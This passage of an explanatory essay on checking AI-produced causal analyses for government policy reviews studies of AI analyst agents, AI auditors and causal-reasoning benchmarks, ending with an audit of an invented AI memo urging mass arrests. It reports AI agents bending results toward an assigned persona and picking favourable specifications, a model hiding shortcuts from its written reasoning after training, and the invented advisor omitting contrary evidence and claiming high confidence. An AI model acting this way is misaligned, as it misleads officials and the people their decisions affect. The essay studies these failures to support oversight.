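Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the human teams with agents built on four language models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. The agents analysed the referee data, a randomized trial of AI help for programmers, and American election surveys. They used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Each agent received a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, and made all the other choices itself. Its prompt also gave it one of five personas, ranging from a sceptic to an analyst told to maximize support for the hypothesis.

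A separate AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked every run's transcript for invented results, wrong estimands and unsuitable statistics. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs, or 67%. Even among these, the estimates for television news ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs that found the hypothesis supported differed between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking persona by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most confirmation-seeking persona and 23% of those with the neutral one, which narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it.

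The programming trial assigned AI help at random, so confounding can't explain why its analysts disagreed. Even when a study's design solves the identification problem, an analyst's choices can change the conclusion.

The auditor, itself Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected 18% of the runs by that model and 48% of those by Qwen3 Coder. Qwen's analyses may have been worse, or the auditor may have been biased towards analyses like its own. It also missed some runs whose verdict contradicted the sign of their estimate, an error the researchers then fixed with a simple rule.

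Results also vary without personas. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models analyse records of government appointments in a Canadian province, with ten attempts for each of 48 combinations of model, prompt style and randomness setting. Attempts with identical settings could give different estimates, even with randomness set to zero. Much of the variation seemed to come from data preparation, such as how the code sorted records or handled missing values. Most attempts found no significant relationship, as did a human analyst, but a few would have led a reader to the opposite conclusion.

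Describing the choices in detail can reduce the variation. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee project and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. An auditor can test a memo by giving several agents the method it describes and checking whether they reproduce its estimate. If their estimates are far apart, the memo has left out choices that affect the result.

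### Opposed beliefs

Bertran and colleagues found that telling an agent a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had much less effect than telling it to search for support. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that a stated belief alone could shift agents' results. They asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, coffee affects health, social media affects teenagers' mental health, and the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they wrote two personas with opposing beliefs, gave each persona to 20 agents, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, with access to its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 to report.

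Agents with opposed personas reported different results on all four questions. For immigration, the researchers could compare the agents with 42 human teams. George Borjas and Nate Breznau had examined how those teams' prior beliefs related to the teams' findings. The teams estimated how support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Pro-immigration teams' estimates averaged 2.8 percentage points higher than those of anti-immigration teams. The gap between the two groups of agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap when calculated from unrounded figures.

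That figure makes the agents look more like the human teams than they were. Measured in standard errors from zero, the gap between the agents was 5.7 and the gap between the human teams only 0.6. The two personas still differed by 0.8 points after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes.

The researchers logged every specification, so they could see how the gap arose. The two personas had nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew over the next nine rounds as the agents decided what to try next, and again when each agent picked its final result. In one case, two agents found nearly the same negative association. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and planned to control for them. Either response is reasonable,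 but an agent that looks for flaws only in results that contradict its persona's view will tend to end up with results that support that view.

Alizadeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that giving agents an anti-immigration view had little effect. The results may differ because Miao and colleagues required 100 attempts and a single winner, which gives even a mild preference many chances to influence the result.

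Reviewers found few serious errors. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final analyses, and at least two of three human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The experts agreed only weakly with one another, so a pass is modest evidence of quality. They also saw a summary of only one specification, not the other 99, so they could not tell whether the agent had picked it for its result.

### Different answers to different questions

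Some of the disagreement between analysts disappears once they agree on the estimand. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the American stock market. One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 5% a year. Both answers are correct because the fund's price roughly doubled. If the number of shares traded falls from 100 to 75 while the price doubles from $1 to $2, the dollar volume rises from $100 to $150.

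The middle half of the estimates from all 150 agents spanned 10.7 percentage points. Among agents using the same measure, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points. Specifying "dollars" or "shares" in the question would have settled the disagreement, but more agents or a better statistical model would not have. The same confusion can arise when an official asks whether raids reduce "violence", since some agents may count attacks and others deaths.

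Miao and colleagues' immigration question had a similar ambiguity. Specifications that measured the number of immigrants already in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that measured new arrivals more often gave positive ones. The pro-immigration agents used new arrivals more often. A reader could think these agents had reached a different answer to the same question when they had chosen a different question. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, though, because similar gaps appeared when the researchers fixed the measures in advance.

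### Agreement among copies of one model

Copies of a model share their training, so they tend to make the same choices. Agreement among 100 runs of one model should therefore reassure an official less than agreement among 100 experts. All 50 of Gao and Xiao's agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 used a measure called the variance ratio to judge how efficient the market was. Of the 100 that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87 used another measure, autocorrelation. Someone who had run only the Opus agents would have seen no disagreement about which measure to use.

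Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) compared AI analysts with people in *AI “Errors”*. In an earlier project, 164 human teams had estimated six trends from 720 million trades in European stock index futures. Huang and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-5.2, which wrote code for the analysis 158 times. On five of the six questions, the middle 80% of estimates spanned a narrower range for the AI than for the human teams. On the simplest question, the trend in clients' share of trading, the range was 0.1 percentage points for the AI and 3.7 for the human teams.

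The AI estimates were closer together largely because the runs made the same choices. Huang and colleagues list these for the question about market efficiency, where the options they considered allow 1,440 specifications:

| Choice | Human teams | AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted a steady trend over time | 36% | 100% |
| Averaged relative changes | 58% | 0% |
| Trimmed or capped outliers | 34% | 0% |
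| Left out trading at the open and close | 24% | 0% |
| Used daily figures | 32% | 1% |

The human choices were not always better. Averaging daily relative changes can badly distort a trend. For example, a series that alternates between 10 and 20 has no trend, but its daily changes of +100% and −50% average +25%. Huang and colleagues accept that the AI runs sometimes avoided a human error, and they don't claim that the human estimates are correct. Their comparison shows that the AI estimates can be close together because the model never uses methods that many experts would try.

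A formula from survey statistics shows how little repetition can add. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 runs are worth about two independent analysts, and so are 1,000. Repeated runs are still useful, because disagreement among them reveals that the answer depends on choices the prompt left open. Agreement shows only that this model reliably gives this answer.

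Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two providers. This helps if the models tend to analyze data differently, but models from different companies can share a blind spot. Gao and Xiao's agents all fitted a steady trend over time, as GPT-5.2 did. The runs also have to be isolated from one another, because in a trial without isolation, some of Gao and Xiao's agents could read each other's output.

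Agents that agree after seeing each other's work provide even less evidence. Gao and Xiao showed every agent the five highest-rated reports and let it revise its own. On some questions the estimates then became nearly identical. But on trading volume, where the five reports used different measures, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. If the agents had seen good reasons to prefer one measure, most would have moved in the same direction. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the reports without judging which measure was better.

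### A specification curve with 12 estimates

An auditor can make analytic choices visible with a specification curve, which sorts the estimates of every reasonable specification from lowest to highest. The full version charts each estimate with its confidence interval and, underneath, the choices that produced it.

Suppose an advisor reports that raids cut attacks by 12%. The auditor first fixes the estimand as the percentage change in recorded attacks in the raided districts over 90 days. Three choices remain: the comparison districts, whether to control for one or six months of earlier attacks, and whether to keep or cap extreme months. They make 3 × 2 × 2, or 12, specifications. The results, which are invented, are:

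| Comparison districts | One month, kept | One month, capped | Six months, kept | Six months, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All others | +8% | +5% | +3% | +1% |
| Neighbours | +2% | −1% | −3% | −4% |
| Similar history | −2% | −5% | −6% | −12% |

In order, the estimates are −12, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, +1, +2, +3, +5 and +8. The auditor reports four things:

- **Median:** −1.5%, halfway between the sixth and seventh estimates.
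- **Range:** from −12% to +8%.
- **Signs:** seven estimates (58%) are negative and five (42%) are positive.
- **The advisor's number:** −12%, the most favourable of the 12.

The last item is a reason to make the advisor defend the specification that gives −12%, but it doesn't prove cherry-picking, because that specification may be the best one. The average estimate in the table is +4.25% when the comparison is all other districts and −6.25% when it is districts with a similar history, so the choice of comparison matters most and the argument should focus on it. Someone who knows how the army chose its targets may be able to say which comparison is fairer. If the raids pushed militants into neighbouring districts, the second row exaggerates the benefit and the auditor should drop it.

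Miao and colleagues built a much larger curve for the immigration question from 4,392 specifications that had passed AI review. The median estimate was −0.0017, or about a sixth of a percentage point less support for welfare, and 71% of the estimates were negative. The central 95% of the estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as a typical specification's confidence interval, so a memo that gave only one such interval would have left out most of the uncertainty.

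### Why the shares are not probabilities

The share of negative results depends on which specifications someone included, so the 71% is not a 71% chance that immigration reduces support for welfare. In the example of the raids, suppose the auditor tries three ways of finding districts with a similar history instead of one, and all three give the same results. There are now 20 specifications, of which 15 are negative, so the negative share has risen from 58% to 75% even though the auditor has learned nothing new about raids.

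Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the alternatives. It is twice the share of specifications with a result at least as extreme in the same direction. The advisor's −12% has an m-value of 2 × 1/12, or 0.17. This is the lowest value possible for a curve with 12 different estimates, so a short curve can't reveal an unusual choice. Miao and colleagues state that an m-value always refers to a particular set of analyses, which depends on the agents, personas and prompts.

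That qualification matters for one of the main findings. Among the human teams' results, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if those results had been typical of the agents' specifications. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried. If people use a wider variety of methods, as the trading study suggests, more of their results will look extreme even without selective reporting. Rebuilding the curve with a different company's agent gave similar m-values, but that agent may have used the same narrow range of methods.

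Every estimate on a long curve can also be wrong. If nobody in the invented country with 200 districts had recorded the threat level, an agent could try 1,000 combinations of models and other variables and find an increase of around 3.8 attacks in all of them, although each crackdown prevents one attack. The estimates would agree closely because the threat level would confound them all.

If the threat is on record but only two specifications in 100 control for it, those two give the correct estimate of −1 and the other 98 give about +3.8. The correct estimate then has an m-value of 0.04 and looks cherry-picked. An auditor therefore has to decide, before counting specifications, which ones could identify the effect.

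### Records of what the agent tried

People who see a single analysis seldom think of alternatives. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people with some statistical training the results of analyses described as AI-generated. For one question, each person saw one analysis, deliberately chosen as the most extreme available. For another, they saw three or nine analyses in a display like a specification curve. When asked what they would try next, only six people named a specific alternative variable or model.

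The researchers scored how far each person's estimate moved towards the extreme result. Someone who starts at 0, sees −12 and ends at −6 moves halfway and scores 0.5. Scores were about 0.28 lower when people saw several analyses (90% interval 0.15 to 0.41), and those people also spent over two minutes longer on the results. Showing nine analyses had no clear advantage over showing three, so a minister may not need to see the whole curve.

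In the study, success means that people end up closer to the median analysis, but the median can be wrong, as in the 200 districts. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues themselves warn that summaries of many analyses can lead readers to mistake what is possible for what is probable.

To check for selection, an auditor needs to know which specifications the agent ran before it chose one. The alternatives in this study came from human experts, so they don't provide that record, and the agent's own account may be incomplete. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalized a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. The reasoning then discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These results show that reasoning with no sign of a shortcut is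 weak evidence that the model didn't take one, although they come from an unusual kind of training and don't indicate how often a deployed advisor leaves something out.

A ministry should therefore use the software that runs the agent's code to keep the log, rather than rely on the agent to write it. The log should save every version of the data, every command and every result, including those from abandoned attempts. If it contains 40 regressions and the memo mentions one, the auditor can compare the reported estimate with the other 39 and ask why the agent rejected them.

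## AI systems as auditors of identification

A log of an agent's regressions can't show whether any of them could have revealed the effect of a raid. To judge that, someone has to read the design of each study. An advisor can cite studies faster than officials can read them, so a ministry may want to have another AI system do this check.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, built ARGUS, a program that uses a language model to audit difference-in-differences studies. ARGUS rates how well the evidence in a paper supports the assumptions behind its estimate. It doesn't estimate the policy's effect or judge whether the published estimate is correct.

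### Eleven checks on one design

ARGUS divides the audit into eleven dimensions, each of which covers a known problem.

| Dimension | Problem |
|---|---|
| Parallel trends | The groups were already diverging before the policy |
| No anticipation | People reacted to the announcement before the policy began |
| Staggered timing | Places that already had the policy serve as the comparison |
| Spillovers | The policy affected the comparison group |
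| Control group | The comparison places differ too much from the treated ones |
| Specification | The model controls for something the policy changed |
| Inference | The standard errors are too small |
| Sample period | The researchers chose a window that favours their result |
| Concurrent policies | Another policy started at the same time |
| Placebo and robustness | The paper reports no test for effects where none should exist |
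| Measurement | The way of recording the outcome changed |

Staggered timing is the least obvious of these. Suppose the army raids one district in January and another in June, and the January raid is still causing attacks in the first district to fall by one a month in June. If the June raid prevents one attack a month, an analyst who uses the first district as the comparison will see equal declines and conclude that the June raid did nothing.

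For each dimension, a rubric states an assumption, a testable implication of that assumption, and the evidence that a credible paper would report. For example, if a government announces a curfew in March and imposes it in June, the assumption is that militants don't change their behaviour before June. This implies that attacks in the curfew and comparison districts should follow the same path from March to May, so a credible paper would report the announcement date and the figures for those months. If militants rushed to attack before the curfew, the later fall in attacks would overstate the curfew's effect.

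The program searches the paper for a fixed list of terms, such as "event study" for parallel trends, and keeps up to four matching sections or captions. The language model then labels each passage as highly relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant, a step called the retrieval gate. If no relevant passage remains, ARGUS abstains and records the risk as "unknown". Otherwise, the model judges whether the evidence is adequate and rates the risk as low, medium or high, giving a short reason and the passages it relied on. ARGUS reads only the captions of figures, so it can miss evidence on trends, which researchers often present in a graph.

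### Planting flaws to create a right answer

Nobody can grade an auditor against a policy's true effect when that effect is unknown. Zhang and colleagues used flaw injection instead. They wrote a short fictional study of an environmental policy with supporting evidence on all eleven dimensions, then made copies that each contained one known flaw. A good auditor should rate the affected dimension as medium or high risk in the flawed copy and low risk in the original.

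In an early version of the test, the detector found every flaw because the researchers had planted each one by adding a sentence that named it, using the same phrases the detector searched for. They then replaced these sentences with two kinds of change. For some flaws, they deleted evidence, such as the section on placebo tests. For others, they rewrote a passage to describe a faulty design in ordinary prose, without those phrases.

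Zhang and colleagues then compared four methods on 11 flaws, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the last three.

| Method | Maximum requests to the model | Flaws found, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0 | 2 |
| One prompt covering all dimensions | 1 | 9 |
| A separate prompt for each dimension, with the full text | 11 | 11 |
| ARGUS, with search and retrieval gate | 22 | 8 |

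All three flaws that ARGUS missed were deletions. Because the relevant section was gone, the search found nothing useful and the program recorded "unknown". A person who opened the paper after each "unknown" could have found these flaws, so how many flaws are missed because of the gate depends on whether the reader follows up.

Keyword matching failed because a flawed study uses the same vocabulary as a sound one. When Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same passages, the model found 10 of the 11 flaws and keyword matching still found 2. But the model also rated 11 to 16% of the undamaged dimensions in the flawed studies as medium or high risk.

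The ranking of the three model-based methods is uncertain. On a larger set of 33 flaws, none of the differences between them was statistically significant. A June 2026 run of ARGUS found all 11 original flaws, but the July runs found only 8, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The same team designed the rubric and the flaws, so flaws written by outsiders could be harder to detect.

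An auditor can also score well by flagging everything. With Claude Opus 4.8 in place of GPT-4o, ARGUS found 30 of the 33 flaws, up from 25. But with Opus it also rated nine of the eleven dimensions in the clean study as medium or high risk, compared with one with GPT-4o. Most of its "detections" were therefore ratings it would have given without the flaws. A ministry that switches its auditor to a newer model should repeat the test on clean text before trusting the higher detection rate.

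### When the auditor misses the evidence

The team also ran ARGUS on 26 economics papers labelled as using difference-in-differences. A fixed rule made it abstain on about 40% of the assessments, and it rated about 44% as high risk. In a simpler version, a single prompt covered the whole paper and let the model answer "unknown" sparingly. The model did so once in 275 assessments, so permission to abstain evidently had little effect.

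To check whether ARGUS's ratings were reasonable, two people outside the team labelled five of the papers on every dimension, making 55 assessments, and resolved their disagreements. ARGUS abstained on 22 of these, although both readers had found relevant evidence in the paper for 19 of them. Of the other 33, ARGUS rated 25 more harshly than the readers did and 8 the same. The readers rated only 2 of the 55 as high risk, while ARGUS gave that rating 24 times.

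Most of the harshness came from treating a failed search as a flaw in the study. A full-length paper nearly always contains a passage with the right vocabulary, so some passage gets through the gate even if the real evidence is elsewhere. The model then finds no support in that passage and, as instructed, treats missing evidence as high risk. Of the 22 assessments based only on partly relevant passages, 20 were rated high risk, and in 19 of those the model had marked the evidence as missing.

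Lowering those 20 ratings to medium raised agreement with the readers from 8 to 25 of the 33, but an auditor that answered "medium" every time would have agreed on 26. The researchers also tested the rule on the same five papers they had used to devise it. The human labels are themselves imperfect, because the two readers were not a panel of specialists in the method, and some of the harsher ratings may have been right.

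Despite the paper's title, none of the 26 studies evaluates a carbon price, an emissions trading scheme or an emission standard. ARGUS is therefore untested on climate policy, as it is on studies of raids or curfews. It also doesn't check whether a test for diverging trends had enough data to detect a divergence. Roth found published economics papers whose tests had too little. A study could report a reassuring but uninformative test and receive a low risk rating.

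### Deleted statements and misquoted sources

Newer models have trouble with deletions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements that it was preregistered and had reported all its measures, and no system flagged the possibility of unreported measures. An auditor of a policy memo needs to consider that possibility to check for selection.

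Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is unknown how many of GPT-5.5's 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, were correct. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and tested 12 systems on both the altered papers and clean copies. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Systems can therefore avoid severe overflagging, at least for errors such as wrong sums and contradictory statements, but deciding whether an identification assumption has enough support takes more judgement.

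The citation results are especially relevant to policy memos, which mostly rely on other people's studies. In the astrophysics papers, a system that had to open the cited sources caught 47% of the planted misquotations, and no other system caught more than 27%. The advantage disappeared on the machine learning papers, where the models seemed to have learned the literature already. An auditor of a memo on a little-studied conflict should probably not rely on a model's memory of the sources.

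### Can models choose a sound design?

Finding a flaw is only part of an audit. If an advisor's design can't support its claim, the ministry will want to know whether another design could. Three benchmarks test this ability:

- Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, ask 174 causal questions about 139 real datasets, and score identification separately from estimation.
- Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, in *CauSciBench*, use over 300 questions from publications, textbooks and simulations, and score each step from the choice of method to the interpretation.
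- Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *InterveneBench*, provide no data. The model reads about a policy from one of 744 published studies and has to propose a way to evaluate it.

Models tend to get the broad type of design right but the details wrong. On the 174 questions, GPT-5.3's strategy was correct 81% of the time, but its full specification was correct only 38% of the time. Its estimate still fell within the reference answer's 95% confidence interval 83% of the time. An auditor that compared only estimates would therefore approve many analyses with an incorrect specification.

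Control variables were the most common problem. GPT-5.3 left out a necessary control in 42 of the 108 cases it got wrong, the same kind of mistake that turns an effect of −1 into +3.8 in the 200 invented districts. Acharya and colleagues found a similar weakness in OpenAI's o3. On data from real studies, it identified the outcome 95% of the time and the treatment 83% of the time, but its accuracy on controls was only 52%. The models also often defaulted to ordinary regression. One question was about how education affects earnings, and the reference answer uses the presence of a nearby college as an instrument. A simple regression of earnings on education could include the effects of ability or family background in its estimate of the effect of schooling.

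Some of the failures are less serious than the 38% suggests. Sawarni and colleagues include 44 questions on regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. In 28 of them, GPT-5.3 called the effect a "local average treatment effect", a term the benchmark reserves for other designs but many economists also use for regression discontinuity. Of the 33 wrong strategies, 24 came from questions about a single programme of home visits to infants, which the model took for a randomized trial. Without those 24 questions, it chose the right strategy 94% of the time. Mistaking a programme for a randomized trial is still dangerous for an auditor, because someone who believes a lottery decided who got the policy has no reason to look for confounders.

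The scores are harder to interpret when the model has no data. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 had the best overall score of any model working alone, 0.578 out of 1, and it chose the same type of design as the original study 49% of the time. With STRIDES, a team of AI agents that propose a design, try it on simulated data and criticize the result, the overall score rose to 0.665, but the type of design matched only 52% of the time. Of the 74 studies in the test, 42 used difference-in-differences, so a model that always chose it would have matched the original study 57% of the time. A design that differs from the published one may also be defensible.

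A more important limitation is that every question in these benchmarks has an answer. An auditor of claims about repression must often conclude that no design can identify the effect from the available records. A model could get a perfect score on all three benchmarks without ever reaching that conclusion.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on simulated systems with known causes. When the question named the comparison to make, the strongest models were nearly perfect, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 50 questions right in one setup. In a harder task, the models could run up to 15 experiments to find out why a production system was failing and repair it. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, both fixed the system and explained the fault correctly in 43% of cases. No model reliably repaired systems whose failures had two independent causes.

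An auditor of past raids can't run experiments, so the second task is only a loose analogy. Still, it suggests that a model may answer "Could the army's prior intelligence explain this result?" much better than "What is wrong with this study?" Someone who knows the conflict can therefore improve an AI audit by giving the model specific suspicions to check.

### Testing an analysis against an experiment

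Observational estimates can occasionally be checked against an experiment. In an American job-training experiment that the economist Robert LaLonde made famous in 1986, training raised participants' annual earnings by an average of $1,794. To test observational methods, researchers discard the experiment's control group and compare the trainees with people from ordinary surveys. The trainees were much poorer to begin with, so a raw comparison puts the effect of training at −$15,205 with one survey and −$8,498 with another. A good analysis should correct for such differences and arrive at roughly +$1,794.

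*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a system from Netflix. One AI agent runs the analysis with a fixed set of statistical tools, and a second, the critic, reviews the diagnostics. Because a model may have memorized the well-known answer of $1,794, the researchers resampled the data, renamed the columns and changed the true effect by known amounts. A memorized answer would have stayed near $1,794, but the system's estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of change in the true effect.

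The median error was 19% (about $340) with the easier survey and 52% (about $930) with the harder one, on an effect of $1,794. When the same model wrote its own analysis code, its error could exceed the effect. In all but one of the runs, the critic rightly withheld approval from the harder comparison because too few of the survey respondents resembled the trainees, a problem it could detect without knowing the true effect.

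However, the critic can only check what the data contain. Without a threat column, each of the 200 invented districts would appear to have a 50% chance of a crackdown. The overlap between the two groups would look perfect, and the critic could approve an estimate of +3.8. Success on job training is also weak evidence of success on raids, which governments have hardly ever tested in an experiment that could be used to check the critic's answers.

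### Independence of auditor and advisor

An auditor is most useful when it catches what the advisor missed. Suppose 100 memos each contain one serious confounder, and the advisor and the auditor each miss 20 of these confounders. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 4 of the same ones. If they tend to find the same cases difficult, the number could be 15. The auditor's test score would be 80% either way, so it doesn't measure how much protection the auditor adds.

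Language models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Choosing an auditor from a different company may not reduce the overlap, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even models built specifically for grading decisions mostly erred where general language models did. A second provider may still help, since Litvak found additional errors by combining different systems but not by rerunning the same model. But a ministry shouldn't treat approval from two companies' models as two independent opinions.

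Changing what information the auditor sees may help more than choosing a model from a different developer. The auditor can work from the original studies and the analysis log, without seeing the advisor's explanation of why the design is sound.

The case for AI auditors is mostly practical. ARGUS costs about 25 cents per paper, applies the same eleven questions to each one, and records the passage behind each rating so a person can check it. An official with time to read 3 of an advisor's 30 sources could use the ratings to choose which 3. ARGUS's answers are less consistent than its questions, however, as the unexplained difference between June and July shows.

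An overly severe auditor does harm even if a person reviews every flag. Suppose 10 of 100 cited studies have a serious flaw, and an auditor catches 8 of them but also flags 30% of the other 90. Of its 35 flags, 27 are false. Officials who keep finding nothing wrong may stop reading the flags, including the 8 that matter. They may also throw out good evidence if they treat a flag as a verdict. For each "high risk" rating, the reviewer should first establish whether the paper contains faulty evidence, no evidence, or evidence that the search missed.

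A ministry can test its own AI advisor and auditor before relying on them. It can take memos that experts have already checked, plant a known flaw in a copy of each, and have the two systems review both versions separately. The clean versions show how often the auditor raises false alarms, and the flawed copies show how often both systems miss the same flaw.

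## A complete audit of an AI memo on repression

A ministry that has tested its AI systems still has to judge each memo they produce. The memo below is invented, but the two studies in it are real. An official had asked an AI advisor for the strongest case for mass arrests. Okumura's models seldom answered practical requests of this kind cautiously.

> **Constructed memo.** The ministry should begin mass arrests in the districts with the most militant activity. Lyall found in a 2009 natural experiment in Chechnya that repression reduces attacks by 24%. In Northern Ireland, LaFree, Dugan and Korte found that the risk of new attacks fell after a major security operation in 1972. No study has proved that mass arrests would backfire here. Mass arrests will therefore reduce attacks by 24%, from 50 a month to 38, within the first year. More people will die with every month of delay. Confidence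 is high.

Both studies exist and both reported a fall in attacks, so an official who only checked the references might approve the memo.

### From mass arrests back to artillery

The auditor first writes out the estimand required to support the recommendation. It is the percentage change in attacks that mass arrests would cause over 12 months in the country's most affected districts, compared with continuing the present policing. The advisor left out the comparison and did not say whom the police would arrest, on what grounds or for how long. Jailing 200 people named by informers is a different policy from jailing every young man in a town, so a single estimate can't describe the effect of both.

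Next, the auditor traces the 24% to its source. It comes from a comparison, over 90 days, of Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled with similar villages that it did not shell. In Lyall's data, the closest thing to the mass arrests the minister is considering is the army's sweeps to check villagers' identities. Lyall used sweeps only to match the villages, so that the shelled ones and the others had experienced about the same number in the previous 90 days (0.48 and 0.45 on average). An auditor with only ten minutes could stop here, because the memo's main number is for shelling rather than mass arrests.

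The 24% figure depends on parallel trends, the weakest assumption of its difference-in-differences design. The Northern Irish result depends on the assumption that violence would not have declined without Operation Motorman, which is doubtful because the army launched the operation in 1972, near the peak of the violence.

The advisor's most damaging omission is from a paper it cited. LaFree, Dugan and Korte examined six British measures, of which internment is the most like mass arrests, and the risk of new attacks rose after internment. The advisor cited only Motorman, a troop surge that was the only one of the six measures followed by a clear fall in risk.

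A search for other studies turns up more evidence that the minister should know about. Zhukov's work on Chechnya suggests that attacks rise with government violence up to a high threshold and fall only beyond it. The implication, according to Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II*, is that a government that represses some but not enough is in the worst position. *Beheading the Hydra* (2016) reports that attacks in Iraq from 2004 to 2009 similarly rose and then fell as violence against insurgents increased. The advisor also missed evidence that might help its case. In Iraq, more roadside bombings followed raids than followed milder measures such as detentions.

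An auditor looking for corrections should also compare versions of each study. The memo calls the Chechen study a "natural experiment", a label Lyall dropped from the subtitle when he published the article.

### Testing the number and reversing the request

Lyall's result is fragile even for shelling. At the weak end of its 95% confidence interval, shelling prevented only about 0.10 attacks per village. The interval would reach zero if, even without shelling, the shelled villages would have improved by 0.10 attacks more than their matches. That difference is one attack for every ten villages over three months, as large as the fall that occurred in the unshelled villages. The auditor could also calculate an E-value, but this test is more direct because the doubtful assumption is about trends.

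The auditor then sends the advisor the official's original request and its reverse, "the strongest case against mass arrests", five times each in new sessions. In this invented audit, the advisor forecasts fewer attacks in all five memos for mass arrests and more attacks in all five against. All ten memos end with "Confidence: high", so the minister can't learn anything about the evidence from that label. The advisor labels none of the memos as advocacy.

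### A source that overstates its own result

Besides internment, the memos against mass arrests cite a preprint on Bangladesh as "clear causal evidence" that repression backfires. They quote the preprint accurately. In July 2024, student protests against job quotas in Bangladesh grew into a national uprising, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resigned on August 5 after a crackdown that killed hundreds. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (Siddiqui and Roy, 2025) examined whether deaths in one of the country's eight divisions (its largest administrative regions) led to more protests there the next day.

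Siddiqui and Roy ran a regression with division and day fixed effects on 488 observations, each covering one division on one day. The division fixed effects remove every stable difference between divisions, such as population or political culture. The day fixed effects remove anything that affects all divisions equally on a given day, such as a national internet shutdown. With both included, more deaths in a division still predicted more protests there the next day. The coefficient, which relates the square roots of the two counts, was 0.222 with a standard error of 0.049. They describe it as "net of all confounding regional and national factors".

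That description is wrong, because fixed effects do not remove local conditions that change from day to day. An invented example with two divisions shows the problem:

| | Protests on Monday | Protests on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Division A | 10 | 21 |
| Division B | 2 | 7 |

The division fixed effects remove A's higher usual level, and the day fixed effects remove the increase of 5 that both divisions share. That leaves (21 − 10) − (7 − 2), or 6 extra protests in A. If four people died in A on Monday and nobody died in B, the regression treats those 6 protests as an effect of the deaths. But perhaps unions in A had called a two-day strike, which led to deadly clashes on Monday and would have grown on Tuesday anyway. The strike is neither a stable feature of A nor a national event, so the fixed effects don't remove its effect on protests. Siddiqui and Roy also control for the previous day's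 protests, which would capture part of the strike. However, Monday's count doesn't include a march that organizers have announced for Tuesday.

The wording goes beyond the data in other ways. Siddiqui and Roy write that "local state killings" fuelled protest, but their variable counts all deaths from political violence, whoever did the killing. They also conclude that the video of police shooting a student on July 16 mattered more than the greater number of deaths on July 19. They base this on a change in the effect that is significant when they split the data at the first date (p = 0.0095) but not at the second (p = 0.063). This contrast is another case of dichotomania, because the data hardly distinguish the two estimated changes (0.33 and 0.22, each with a standard error of about 0.12).

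The crackdown may well have backfired. Protests had been concentrated around the capital, Dhaka, and spread across the country after July 16. But if people everywhere reacted to the same video, the day fixed effects remove that reaction, so the regression can't measure the most plausible form of backlash in this case.

An advisor that repeats "clear causal evidence" passes on this overclaim even if its citation is accurate, and journalists do the same. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) describes a front-page New York Times article from 2010 about an estimate that a standout kindergarten teacher is worth $320,000 a year. The columnist used the estimate to recommend higher pay for the best teachers, though at the time the public could read only a set of conference slides that lacked the detail needed to assess it. An auditor should ignore a source's adjectives and work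 out from its design what it could have shown.

### Specifications and the verdict

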